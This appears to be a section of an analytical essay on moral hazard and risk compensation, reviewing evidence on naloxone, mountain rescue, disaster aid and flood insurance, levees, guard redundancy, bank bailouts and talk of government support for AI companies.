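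In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) challenged the evidence for riskier drug use more directly. He argued that Doleac and Mukherjee had used internet search data whose origin could not be verified, incorrect dates for the laws and invalid statistical tests. According to Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, he also objected that hospital data were missing for some quarters in fifteen states, and that the theft records he found showed almost no opioid-related thefts in 2015. After correcting the problems, Alexeev found no increase in opioid-related emergency admissions, which he described to Filter as "a very precise zero".

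Doleac and Mukherjee reanalysed parts of their work after the criticism in 2018 and stood by their conclusions. They do not appear to have published a reply to Alexeev. Unless they can answer his objections about the data and dates, their estimates are not good evidence that naloxone makes people take more risks. Alexeev's own result does not fully support his conclusion that moral hazard lacks empirical support, because total admissions can stay level if some people take more risks while others avoid hospital. The only part of the original finding that survives is that the early laws did little to reduce deaths, and Peet and colleagues can explain that without any change in how people use drugs.

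Drug users' own accounts also count against a large effect. *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd* reports interviews in which people revived with naloxone described severe withdrawal, which one called the worst pain he had ever felt. Everyone interviewed denied taking more risks because naloxone was available, though some thought other people might. They may have been reluctant to admit it, but the withdrawal gives them a plausible reason to avoid needing naloxone. The climber in the earlier example would also stay careful if being rescued were bad enough. A study of 44 states, *Naloxone expansion is not associated with increases in adolescent heroin use* (2023), found no sign that wider access had led more teenagers to use heroin or inject drugs.

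### Mountains, beacons and airbags

The evidence on mountain rescue is much thinner. On Denali it consists mainly of rangers' observations, counts of rescues, and Clark and Lee's argument that a rescue service could increase deaths. The rangers' account of underequipped teams that relied on others is credible, but rangers spend more time with teams that get into trouble than with other teams. They also cannot see how the same people would have climbed if no one else had been on the mountain. The 17 incidents that the Miami Herald counted in 2026 are weak evidence about behaviour without the number of climbers, the weather and comparable figures for other seasons.

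Comparing accidents before and after a rescue service begins can also mislead. If a park hires rescuers after an unusually bad season, accidents may fall the next year just because that season is a normal one, which could hide an increase in risk-taking. If the park hires them because more people are coming to climb, accidents may rise even though each climber is as careful as before.

Emergency beacons, which send a distress call and the owner's position by satellite, make rescue counts even harder to interpret. Suppose ten hikers a year break a leg in a remote valley, and only four manage to call for help. If all ten carried beacons, rescues would rise from four to ten with no change in how anyone hiked. Some of the six extra rescues might replace deaths or long walks out. To detect risk compensation, a researcher would have to find out whether people with beacons chose harder routes or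 packed less than they would have without them.

An avalanche airbag inflates to help keep a skier near the surface of the snow. Researchers can use records of people caught in avalanches to measure how well airbags work, but not to tell whether wearers get caught more often. If an airbag halved a skier's chance of dying when caught, she would lose the whole benefit by getting caught twice as often. She knows she is wearing it and can choose a steeper slope because of it, so Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation are easy to meet.

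Comparing skiers who own airbags with those who don't would probably exaggerate the effect, because owners, like the Danish PrEP users, may already have been taking more risks. Asking skiers which slope they would choose avoids that problem, but they face no real danger when they answer, as in the roofing simulation. There is too little evidence on either airbags or beacons to estimate how much riskier behaviour offsets their protection.

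## Disaster aid and flood defences when protection fails

Much of the help people receive after a flood is money for rebuilding. Homeowners could have insured against the same loss, so researchers can look for changes in behaviour in insurance records. These records are better evidence of precautions than counts of mountain rescues are. Economists call it charity hazard when people buy less insurance, or prepare less, because they expect disaster aid.

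Many homes at risk of flooding have no flood insurance. *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance* (Landry, Turner and Petrolia, 2021) reports that Hurricane Harvey did an estimated $125 billion of damage in and around Houston, but flood insurance had paid out only $4.9 billion by late January 2018. One possible reason for the gap is that people who expected disaster aid did not buy insurance.

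### Aid and flood insurance in the United States

Most American flood insurance comes from a programme run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which also makes grants to households after disasters. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, compared insurance purchases with grants from 2000 to 2011. They found that grants reduced average cover the following year by $4,000 to $5,000 (about 3%), more than the average flood grant of $2,984. Government loans, which people have to repay, had no consistent effect.

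The number of policies did not fall, but it was unlikely to, because anyone who accepts a grant has to buy insurance. The same requirement may explain why *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found 5.2% more policies in a county the year after a federal payout. Kousky (2016) noted in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* that researchers had usually attributed such purchases to learning and psychological biases. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) studied federal money for clean-up and public infrastructure, which does not require households to buy insurance. They found that a smaller share of households held policies where that spending rose.

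In a September 2010 survey, Landry and colleagues asked property owners near the Gulf Coast how likely they were to qualify for a grant to repair their homes. In a simple comparison, people who thought they had a reasonable chance were 8 percentage points more likely to have flood insurance, the opposite of charity hazard. But this comparison could mislead, because people who have lived through storms may know more about both insurance and aid.

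To get round this, the researchers used two influences on expectations that should have no other effect on insurance: the amount of aid each county had recently received and the number of local members of Congress who had sat on committees overseeing FEMA. They also excluded households that might have received grants themselves, leaving 548. In this analysis, people who expected a grant were 33 percentage points less likely to be insured, and other versions gave figures from 25 to 42.

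The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The estimate of 33 has a margin of error running from 9 to 57, and nine in ten of the households lived in Florida or Texas, so the count of senators distinguishes between very few places. County aid is a better measure, although residents of a county that received a lot of it had probably also seen storm damage nearby. That should have made them more inclined to insure, which would make charity hazard look smaller than it is.

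### Underestimating floods and overestimating aid

Some evidence supports a simpler explanation for low cover, that people don't expect a flood. Only 28% of the Gulf Coast households both knew whether they were in a high-risk flood zone and understood that a hurricane this year does not change the chance of one next year. Landry and colleagues also cite an industry study in which 43% of American households wrongly believed that their ordinary home insurance covered flooding. IAIS's *Identify and address insurance protection gaps* (2025), a paper by insurance supervisors, attributes low cover in poorer countries to low incomes, mistrust of insurers, limited awareness of risk and reliance on aid.

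Underestimating the risk of a flood cannot alone explain why expecting a grant makes a difference, because someone who expects no flood has no use for aid either. Landry and colleagues found that the effect of expecting a grant remained after they adjusted for how many major hurricanes each household expected and how much damage it thought one would do. These households also seemed to take the risk seriously. On average they expected nearly seven major hurricanes in their community over 50 years, and damage of about a third of their home's value.

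Many of them may instead have overestimated the aid. Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that does $60,000 of damage. The expected loss is $600 a year, close to the $640 or so that an average policy cost in 2018. A $3,000 grant is worth $30 a year to an uninsured owner, which would sway only someone who was almost indifferent about buying insurance. If she believes the grant will pay for all the repairs, it is worth $600 a year to her and she has little reason to buy a policy. An effect anywhere near 33 points therefore suggests that people overrate the grants, much as some climbers on Denali assume a helicopter will come for them. Uninsured owners who make this mistake pay for most of the flood damage themselves.

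The evidence on physical precautions is mixed. Landry and colleagues cite one study in which New Yorkers who expected federal aid were less likely to raise their homes above flood level, and another in which German homeowners who expected government relief did more to protect theirs.

### Herders in Mongolia and governments that receive aid

Roeckert, Mogge and colleagues (2026), in *Charity hazard in climate adaptation*, ran the first randomised test. Herders in western Mongolia can lose much of their livestock in an extreme winter, and can buy insurance that pays out when animal deaths in their district pass a threshold. In March 2021, during a harsh winter, a charity sent about $238 to each household in a group the researchers had chosen at random. Insurance for the next winter was on sale until the end of June.

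Among the 810 households in the analysis, 15% of those without the payment bought insurance. The payment raised that share by an estimated 4 percentage points, with a margin of error ranging from a 2-point fall to a 10-point rise. Households that had bought insurance the year before became 17 points more likely to buy it again.

A single payment evidently did not discourage many herders from buying insurance. It is harder to tell whether they would buy more if they expected no aid at all. The payment made the average premium of about $37 easier to afford, which may have masked some charity hazard. Aid agencies had also helped herders in several earlier winters, so households in both groups may have expected help in the next one.

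Governments can rely on aid too. In *Aid, catastrophes and the Samaritan's dilemma*, Raschky and Schwindt (2016) used data on 5,089 major natural disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012 to estimate how past foreign aid affected the number of disasters and the number of deaths. Governments can influence both, because shelters and sound buildings can keep a cyclone from becoming a disaster. They concluded that aid had discouraged governments from protecting their people, especially in poorer countries with weaker political institutions.

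This evidence is weaker than that from the American studies, because deaths are an indirect measure of preparation and donors tend to give more to countries that are already poor and exposed. Aid can also pay for protection. In an earlier version, *Aid, natural disasters and the samaritan's dilemma*, aid's tendency to discourage preparation outweighed its protective effect for storms, but the results for floods and earthquakes were mixed. As with the smugglers' boats, the people at risk often did not choose the precautions.

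### Gilbert White and the levee effect

Unlike disaster aid, levees are meant to prevent floods. The geographer Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (his 1942 dissertation, published in 1945) that levees and dams could make matters worse. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which has built many of them, credits him with showing that flood control can increase damage when people risk their lives and money on land they believe is safe. ASFPM's *Gilbert F. White, PhD* quotes his best-known line: "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man."

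His idea became known as the levee effect. Protection against frequent small disasters attracts people and property, which makes the rare large one worse. People build because a levee already exists, whereas in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example they build because they expect one.

Levees seem to attract houses. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared American areas before and after they gained a levee with areas that had none, and found that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades but faded. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, studied thousands of levees using about 70 years of land records. They found that building had sped up more behind levees than in the surrounding counties, though in some counties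 it slowed after the levee went up. They thought American laws and regulations might have gradually reversed the effect.

An engineer quoted in *Unnatural Disaster* explained that once a levee meets the standards of the federal insurance programme, the usual controls on building in a flood plain no longer apply behind it. Some of the new houses may therefore be there because the law now allows them, even if nobody feels safer.

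Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024), in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, suspected that flood maps have a similar effect, pushing development just outside the mapped zone, where the rules stop. Across 2,330 counties, 24% of all developed land lay within 250 metres outside the zone's edge. But if the maps were pushing builders there, development should have grown fastest near the edge, and between 2001 and 2019 it grew by 17% to 20% at every distance outside the zone. The concentration near the edge may simply reflect a long-standing preference for living near rivers.

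### Deaths behind the levee

*When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito, 2026) reviewed 56 case studies of levees and other protective measures. About 70% reported conclusive evidence that protection had increased risk in some way, and about 5% found that the effect was absent or had been reduced. However, 43% of the studies looked only at how many people or buildings were exposed, which the reviewers considered insufficient to show whether protection had increased risk. Researchers may also choose places where they already suspect the effect, so these percentages do not show how often levees increase risk.

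*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) compares flood deaths along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where a levee from the 1960s runs along the west bank but not the east. In one pair of districts, population density was rising by 22 people per square kilometre a year on the protected side and by 10 on the other. A record flood in 2017 covered similar shares of the protected and unprotected areas studied, but it killed 3 in every 100,000 people in the protected rural area and 1 in 100,000 in the unprotected one. In the two towns compared, it killed 2 in 100,000 people in the better protected town and 1 in 100,000 in the other.

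Given the populations of the four areas, these rates amount to only about nine deaths in total, so a single capsized boat could have reversed the result. Ferdous and colleagues advised caution, partly because the areas differed in other ways, such as literacy. They also noted that the protected areas suffered less damage in ordinary years and had grown richer.

They gave a much deadlier example from the village of Char Jabbar, also in Bangladesh. Many people moved there after new levees went up in 1964, and about 6,000 died when a cyclone sent water over the levees in November 1970. The death toll doesn't show how many of the dead would have lived somewhere safer without the levees.

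### How much building cancels the benefit

Suppose a flood that would destroy 10 houses has a 10% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is one house a year. A levee then cuts the chance to 1%, and people build more houses behind it.

| | Yearly chance of flood | Houses | Houses lost in a flood | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 10% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Levee, no new houses | 1% | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
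| Levee, some building | 1% | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Levee, more building | 1% | 200 | 200 | 2 |

The break-even rule for safety equipment also applies here, with exposure counted in houses instead of risky acts. If protection averts a share *r* of disasters, exposure can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*) before expected harm exceeds its old level. That factor is 10 if protection averts 90% of disasters and 100 if it averts 99%.

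With 200 houses, the expected loss is twice what it was before the levee. In an average century, the town used to have ten floods that each destroyed 10 houses, and now it has one that destroys 200. The levee has a 74% chance of holding for 30 years in a row, so most residents could live there for the length of a mortgage without seeing any reason to worry.

The effect that Georgic and Klaiber measured is too small to produce growth of this size by itself. Suppose the town would have added one house a year without the levee and adds 1.5 a year with it. After 50 years it has 85 houses instead of 60. Its expected loss is 0.85 houses a year, compared with 6 without the levee, so the extra building has cancelled only about 5% of the levee's benefit. The comparison is with 6 rather than the town's original loss of one house a year because the town would have grown anyway.

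The rule is less reassuring when the floods that get past the levee are the worst ones. Suppose the 10% consists of a 9% chance of a shallow flood, which destroys a tenth of each house's value, and a 1% chance of a deep flood, which destroys everything. A levee that stops only the shallow floods averts 90% of floods but just 47% of the expected harm. Exposure then needs to grow to only 1.9 times its old level to bring expected harm back to where it was before the levee. Planners should therefore set *r* to the share of harm averted, which can be much lower than the share of floods averted.

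Even a higher expected loss may be worth accepting. Each new household in the first example expects to lose 1% of a house a year. If living by the river is worth 2% of a house a year to the household, it gains more than it loses. But if disaster aid covers nine-tenths of the damage, a family will also move in when living there is worth only 0.2%, because its own share of the loss is 0.1% and taxpayers bear the rest. Aid and levees can thus reinforce each other, because the levee makes floods rare and aid covers most of the residents' losses when one happens.

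### Lost skills and equipment

The break-even rule assumes that each household is as well prepared for a flood as it was before the levee. Suppose keeping a boat costs a family 1 a year and would save it 20 in a flood. If the yearly chance of flooding is 10%, the boat saves 2 a year on average and is worth keeping. If a levee cuts that chance to 1%, the boat saves only 0.2 a year and is no longer worth keeping. People also have less experience of floods. The levee raises the chance of going 20 years without one from 12% to 82%, so many young adults will never have had to decide when to leave or where to go.

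Exposure would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit of a levee that stops 90% of floods. If the loss of boats and know-how tripled the harm per house when a flood came, exposure would have to grow only 3.3 times. People who rely on a rescue service, or on an AI that averts disasters, could also lose the means to cope on their own and suffer more harm if it ever failed.

Flood deaths in Bangladesh, relative to the area under water, have fallen since the 1970s, and Ferdous and colleagues cite research that credits better warnings, education and experience of floods. They also cite a finding that people adapt less in these ways where flood defences are very strong. But trusting a protector does not always make people careless. *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards*, a review of 100 works, found that trust was associated with greater resilience in 58% of the relationships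 studied and with lower resilience in 33%. For instance, trust in a warning service could make people leave sooner.

### Guards who rely on other guards

A safeguard can also weaken because its operators know that other safeguards exist. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. One reason was what he called social shirking, in which people do less because they assume someone else will do the job. Psychologists have documented similar behaviour among bystanders in emergencies.

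Suppose a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an intruder, and any one guard is enough. Two guards who are each as alert as the lone guard and act independently would stop 94% of intruders. If each becomes less alert because of the other, the pair still does better than a lone guard as long as each has more than a 50% chance of stopping an intruder.

In Sagan's model of shirking, every extra guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption. He tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. The table shows the chance that the whole force stops an intruder.

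| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version implies that six guards are useless, which is hard to believe when so many sites employ more than six. Bunn added that larger numbers can make guards more effective. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but they might fight if they had a chance of winning. No public data showed how strong any of these effects were, so Bunn suggested measuring them in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

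Shirking may do more damage when combined with another problem Sagan raised, a single fault that defeats every safeguard at once. A second engine protects an aircraft if the first one stops, but not if the first one catches fire and brings the plane down. The equivalent among guards is an insider working for the attackers, and each new recruit raises the chance of hiring one. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a growing guard force in *How a System Backfires*. Shirking alone only wasted effort, but infiltration made security decline as the force grew, and shirking made that decline worse.

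## Bailouts and the risks taken by firms

A firm that expects a bailout can choose investments that are more likely to fail, whereas a homeowner who expects disaster aid does not make a flood more likely. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they have put into a company. Any further losses fall on its lenders, and a government that bails the company out takes over some or all of those losses.

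### A losing bet that pays the owners

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 90 to its creditors, so the owners' stake is worth 10. It can keep its safe assets or switch to a gamble that is equally likely to turn them into 120 or 60.

| | Safe assets | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average from gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 10 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Creditors | 90 | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 60 | 90 |

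The gamble destroys 10 on average, but the owners gain 5 because the creditors lose 15.

Creditors who can see what the bank is doing will charge more for the risk. They would lend 90 to a gambling bank only if it promised to repay 120, because the gamble fails half the time and they then get just 60, for an average of 90. Repaying 120 would leave the owners nothing even if the gamble succeeded, so they keep the safe assets. If the government guarantees the debt, the creditors get their 90 whatever happens and have no reason to charge more or even to watch the bank. The owners then gamble, and taxpayers pay 30 each time the gamble fails.

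A guarantee can therefore encourage gambling even when the government lets the owners lose everything. If the government also restores their stake to 10 after a failure, the gamble is worth 20 to them.

Owners with more to lose are less inclined to gamble. If the bank owed only 75, they would turn the gamble down, because it would cut the value of their stake from 25 to 22.5. This is one reason regulators make banks hold capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. Owners can weaken that protection by paying themselves dividends, because the money paid out can no longer absorb the bank's losses. *Payout Restrictions and Bank Risk Shifting* predicts that limits on such payments lower the value of a bank's shares and raise the value of its debt.

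### German savings banks without their guarantee

Governments usually guarantee banks during a crisis, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the guarantee from the effect of the crisis. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) avoided this problem by studying a guarantee that ended in calmer times. The German state had long guaranteed the debts of the country's savings banks. Commercial banks complained that this gave their rivals an unfair advantage, and in July 2001, after a lawsuit, the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantee. It covered some new debts until July 2005 and none after that.

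The researchers followed 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. They measured each customer's financial health with a Z-score, which combines figures such as profits, sales and debts. Safer firms have higher scores. After the ruling, the average borrower's score rose by 7.7% and the average loan shrank by 17.5%. The banks had dropped some of their riskiest customers and become stricter about new ones. The remaining borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more in interest, although they were safer.

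A recession in 2002 and 2003 might have made every bank more cautious, so Gropp and colleagues made two further comparisons. Average scores rose by 0.29 at savings banks that had lent to riskier firms before the ruling, compared with 0.08 at the safer savings banks. Some of that gap may only reflect the tendency of unusually low scores to move back towards the average. The researchers also compared the savings banks with German banks that had never had the guarantee. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Houben, 2014), a digest of the published study, reports that the two groups took clearly different amounts of risk while the guarantee lasted and became more alike once it ended.

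This is strong evidence that the guarantee had led to riskier lending. The estimate for interest rates is less secure than the others. In a 2010 version of the paper, also called *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking*, the increase was 0.46 points, while the results for borrowers' health and loan size were almost the same in both versions.

Local governments own the savings banks, so the gains from risky lending did not go to private shareholders. The guarantee probably worked mainly through creditors, who had little reason to care how risky the banks were. When its removal was announced, investors demanded higher interest rates on savings banks' bonds. The study does not show that all the lost lending was wasteful. German law requires savings banks to give local households and firms easy access to credit, and some of the firms the banks turned away may have had projects worth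 financing.

### Expected rescues and actual ones

The savings banks had a legal guarantee, but most firms can only guess whether a government will save them. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, estimated how such guesses affect the risks banks take. Riskier banks are more likely to need rescuing, so a simple comparison of risk and bailouts might not show which caused the other. They therefore used regional political factors, which helped explain which German banks received bailouts but, they argued, did not directly affect how much risk the banks took.

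"Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard: Evidence from Germany" used data from 1995 to 2006 and found that a large rise in bailout expectations (two standard deviations) increased a bank's probability of official distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. This estimate depends on the assumption that regional politics affected risk only through expected bailouts. The assumption would be false if, for example, politicians also pressed banks to lend to struggling local employers.

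In an earlier version, Dam and Koetter (2011) also looked at how supervisors could reduce moral hazard. Measures aimed directly at a bank's managers reduced it, penalties reduced it less, and warnings had no effect.

*Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) examines how American banks behaved after a government bailout. The US government bailed out more than 700 firms under a law passed in 2008. Using data on which banks had applied, the researchers compared approved banks with rejected ones and adjusted for changes in the demand for credit. The approved banks then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities.

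Regulators' usual measures did not reveal this. A rule might require a bank to hold $8 of capital for every $100 it lends to companies, whether a borrower has a 1% or a 5% chance of defaulting. A bank that replaces safe companies with risky ones then earns more interest without needing more capital. Most of the shift Duchin and Sosyura found was of this kind, so the aided banks looked safer by the official ratios while their risk of default rose.

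The extra risk seems to have more than offset the protection from the government's money. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, a presentation of the researchers' early results, reported that the aided banks' beta, a measure of how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market, rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009. It should have fallen, because the banks now had less debt relative to their assets. But 2009 was an unusual year for bank shares, and officials did not choose banks at random, so the comparison with rejected banks is less convincing than evidence from a court ruling that applied to every savings bank at once.

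### Reasons to fail together

A government may be willing to let one bank close but not twenty. Collective moral hazard occurs when many parties take the same risk because they will be rescued only if many of them fail at once. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) describes one version. When a single bank fails, a healthy bank can buy it, so the regulator doesn't need to step in. When many fail, too few healthy banks remain to buy them, and the regulator's best choice is then to rescue some or all of them.

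Consider two banks that each have a 10% chance of failing. They can make different investments, whose results are unrelated, or the same one.

| | Different investments | Same investment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank fails | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that exactly one bank fails | 18% | 0% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 10% |

If both banks fail, a rescue leaves each bank's owners with 20. If only one fails, its owners get nothing, and the survivor gains 5 by buying it cheaply. With different investments, these outcomes add an average of 0.65 to each bank's value (a 1% chance of 20 plus a 9% chance of 5). With the same investment, they add 2 (a 10% chance of 20). Each bank therefore does better by copying the other, and would do so whenever a rescue was worth more to its owners than the chance to buy the other bank cheaply.

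The chance that both banks fail has risen tenfold, but a supervisor who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong, because neither has become more likely to fail. Acharya and Yorulmazer found that this incentive is stronger for small banks, whereas the better-known "too big to fail" worry concerns large ones. In the example, a small bank that could not afford to buy its larger rival would have less to gain from surviving alone.

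*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) describes a similar problem when the rescuer cannot choose whom to help. Banks commonly borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, which is profitable but leaves them in trouble if they cannot renew their borrowing in a crisis. A central bank can cut interest rates, which helps every bank that needs to borrow. The cut does much the same harm to the rest of the economy whether one bank needs it or all of them do.

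In a hypothetical example, there are ten banks and a 10% chance of a crisis each year. Short-term borrowing earns a bank an extra 1 a year but costs it 20 in a crisis unless the central bank cuts interest rates. A cut prevents those losses but costs everyone else 120, so the central bank will cut rates only if more than six banks would otherwise lose 20 each.

If the other nine are cautious, a bank that borrows short gains 1 and loses an average of 2, so it stays cautious. If the other nine borrow short, the central bank will cut rates in any crisis, so a cautious bank gives up 1 a year for no benefit. Both patterns are equilibria. When all ten borrow short, they earn an extra 10 a year in total, but the rescues cost the rest of the economy an average of 12.

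As in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, each party's reason to take the risk depends on how many others have taken it. Farhi and Tirole proposed that regulators act before a crisis by requiring banks to hold a minimum amount of assets they can quickly turn into cash, and by checking the quality of those assets.

Farhi and Tirole noted that before the 2008 crisis, commercial banks had promised to support separate investment vehicles that had almost no capital and had to renew their borrowing about every month. This fits the theory but does not prove it, because banks may make similar investments after reading the same forecasts or because a falling market hits all of them. It is harder to show that they chose to resemble each other in the hope of a joint rescue. The studies of German and American banks measured each bank's own risk, not its similarity to other banks.

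### How a promised rescue could make banks safer

When a bank fails, its owners lose both their stake and the profits it would have made later. In the opening example, the gamble gains the owners 5 on average but gives them an even chance of losing the bank, so they will refuse it if the bank's future profits are worth more than 10 to them. Guarantees can raise the value of those profits by lowering the bank's borrowing costs. Gropp and colleagues recognised that this could make guaranteed banks more careful, and set out to see which effect was larger.

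Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999), in *Bank Bailouts*, used this "value effect" to argue that a central bank could reduce risk by committing in advance to rescue banks in certain circumstances, such as a severe economic shock. This contradicts the common advice that central banks should stay vague about which banks they will help.

Suppose the bank earns 1.5 a year, and each year there is a 20% chance of a recession that would close even a careful bank. A careful bank would last five years on average, so its future profits are worth 7.5 (ignoring interest), which is too little to keep the owners from gambling. If a promise of rescue halves the yearly chance of closure to 10%, the bank would last ten years on average. Its future profits are then worth 15, and the owners no longer want to risk them.

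The promise works only if it excludes banks that fail because they gambled. If the central bank saved those banks too and left their owners in charge, the owners would keep their future profits whether or not they gambled, so they would gamble again. Like the rescuers on Denali, the central bank must therefore be able to tell misfortune from recklessness and be willing to let reckless banks close.

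The German guarantee had no such condition and covered a savings bank's debts whatever caused its problems. Evidence from its removal suggests that moral hazard outweighs the value effect for guarantees of that kind, but it does not test the narrower promise that Levy Yeyati and Cordella had in mind. Their premise that guarantees make a bank more valuable has some support. Hainz, an economist at Germany's ifo Institute, notes that the Landesbanken, which are larger regional state banks, lost franchise value and paid more to borrow when the same reform removed their guarantee.

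Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, gave another reason why rescue might encourage care. A prudent bank can still fail because other banks' failures spread to it. Suppose being careful costs a bank 3 and saves it an average of 5 when other banks are sound. If there is a 50% chance that other banks' failures will bring it down anyway, care saves only 2.5 on average, which is less than it costs. A bailout that stops failures from spreading makes care worthwhile again. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski expected this effect to matter most when failures spread easily and the owners of rescued banks gain little. They concluded that governments should perhaps make bailouts less generous to owners instead of harder to obtain.

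### Whether creditors still expect bailouts

The interest rates lenders charge a bank give some idea of how likely they think a bailout is. If they expect the government to repay them, they charge a risky bank almost as little as a safe one. Hett and Schmidt found that the link between a firm's riskiness and the prices of its debt and shares weakened after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, and almost disappeared after Lehman Brothers failed later that year. The effect was stronger for investment banks and large financial institutions, and firms outside finance showed no comparable change.

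After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wrote rules meant to make creditors bear losses when a large bank fails. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) estimates how much expectations of a bailout changed for the American banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system. For the same risk of insolvency, these banks paid roughly 170% more for wholesale borrowing (money from professional investors rather than ordinary depositors) after the crisis than before it.

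A simplified calculation, with invented bailout probabilities, shows what an increase of that size could mean. In it, creditors lose money only when a bank becomes insolvent and nobody rescues it. If the chance of a rescue falls from 70% to 19%, the chance of no rescue rises from 30% to 81%, and creditors' expected loss rises by 170%. Lenders can therefore conclude that a bank is more dangerous to lend to even though the bank itself has not changed.

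These prices reflect creditors' beliefs, which can be wrong. In EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, a note on a 2020 version of the research, Duffie cautioned that nobody yet knew whether governments would have the resolve to impose losses when the next important bank was about to fail.

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Both were much smaller than the banks that Berndt and colleagues studied. The US government protected all their depositors, including those with far more than the $250,000 that deposit insurance covered, but not their shareholders or some of their bondholders. The Federal Reserve also offered to lend other banks the full face value of bonds they pledged as collateral, although rising interest rates had made many of those bonds worth less.

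The bondholders' losses are consistent with what Berndt and colleagues found. The depositors' rescue shows that the government may protect creditors whom its own rules left exposed, even when their bank is not among the very largest. Officials acted because they feared that withdrawals would spread to other banks, many of which had lost money on the same kinds of bonds. As in Farhi and Tirole's model, the Federal Reserve's loans helped banks with a shared exposure. But none of this establishes that banks bought the bonds because they expected help.

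### Expected support for AI companies

People discussing AI companies now raise the possibility of bailouts because the companies and their suppliers are spending so much. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that the biggest technology firms spent about $800 billion in 2026 on building and equipping data centres. It also cites a projection by the Columbia University economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that total AI investment could reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032.

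In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke of a government "backstop" to help finance the construction of data centres. Dow Jones' *Is AI Too Big to Fail?* (2025) quotes her describing "the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". After criticism, she said she had meant only that government and the private sector should each play their part (Wheeler, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

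David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. The regulator in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model likewise lets a bank close when others can take its place. Sacks's argument doesn't cover the case where several developers fail together because demand for AI falls short of what they all expected.

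Despite such denials, some on Wall Street expected a government backstop if funding for the largest AI builders ran out, according to Dow Jones' *The Debt-Fueled AI Build-Out May Already be Too Big to Fail*. The US government may also become a part-owner of an AI company. In June, President Trump spoke favourably of partnerships between the public and AI companies (quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The following month, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described reported talks about a 5% stake in OpenAI. A public stake would give taxpayers a share of the gains as well as the losses, but it would also give the government another reason to keep the company from failing.

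The clearest government intervention so far involved no public money. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after allegations about his personal conduct, and technology shares fell. Trump pressed the board to reinstate Huang, which it did on 23 November. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions who called Huang himself "too big to fail". When asked whether the fall in Nvidia's shares had influenced him, Trump replied, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term" (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*).

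Critics took the episode as a sign of what might follow. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that if AI companies fail, "Big Tech oligarchs must bail them out, not taxpayers". A few days before Huang's return, the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, had already asked Democrats to rule out an AI bailout under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Such a promise has the usual problem of time inconsistency, because the politicians who made it would have to keep it while pensions and jobs were at risk.

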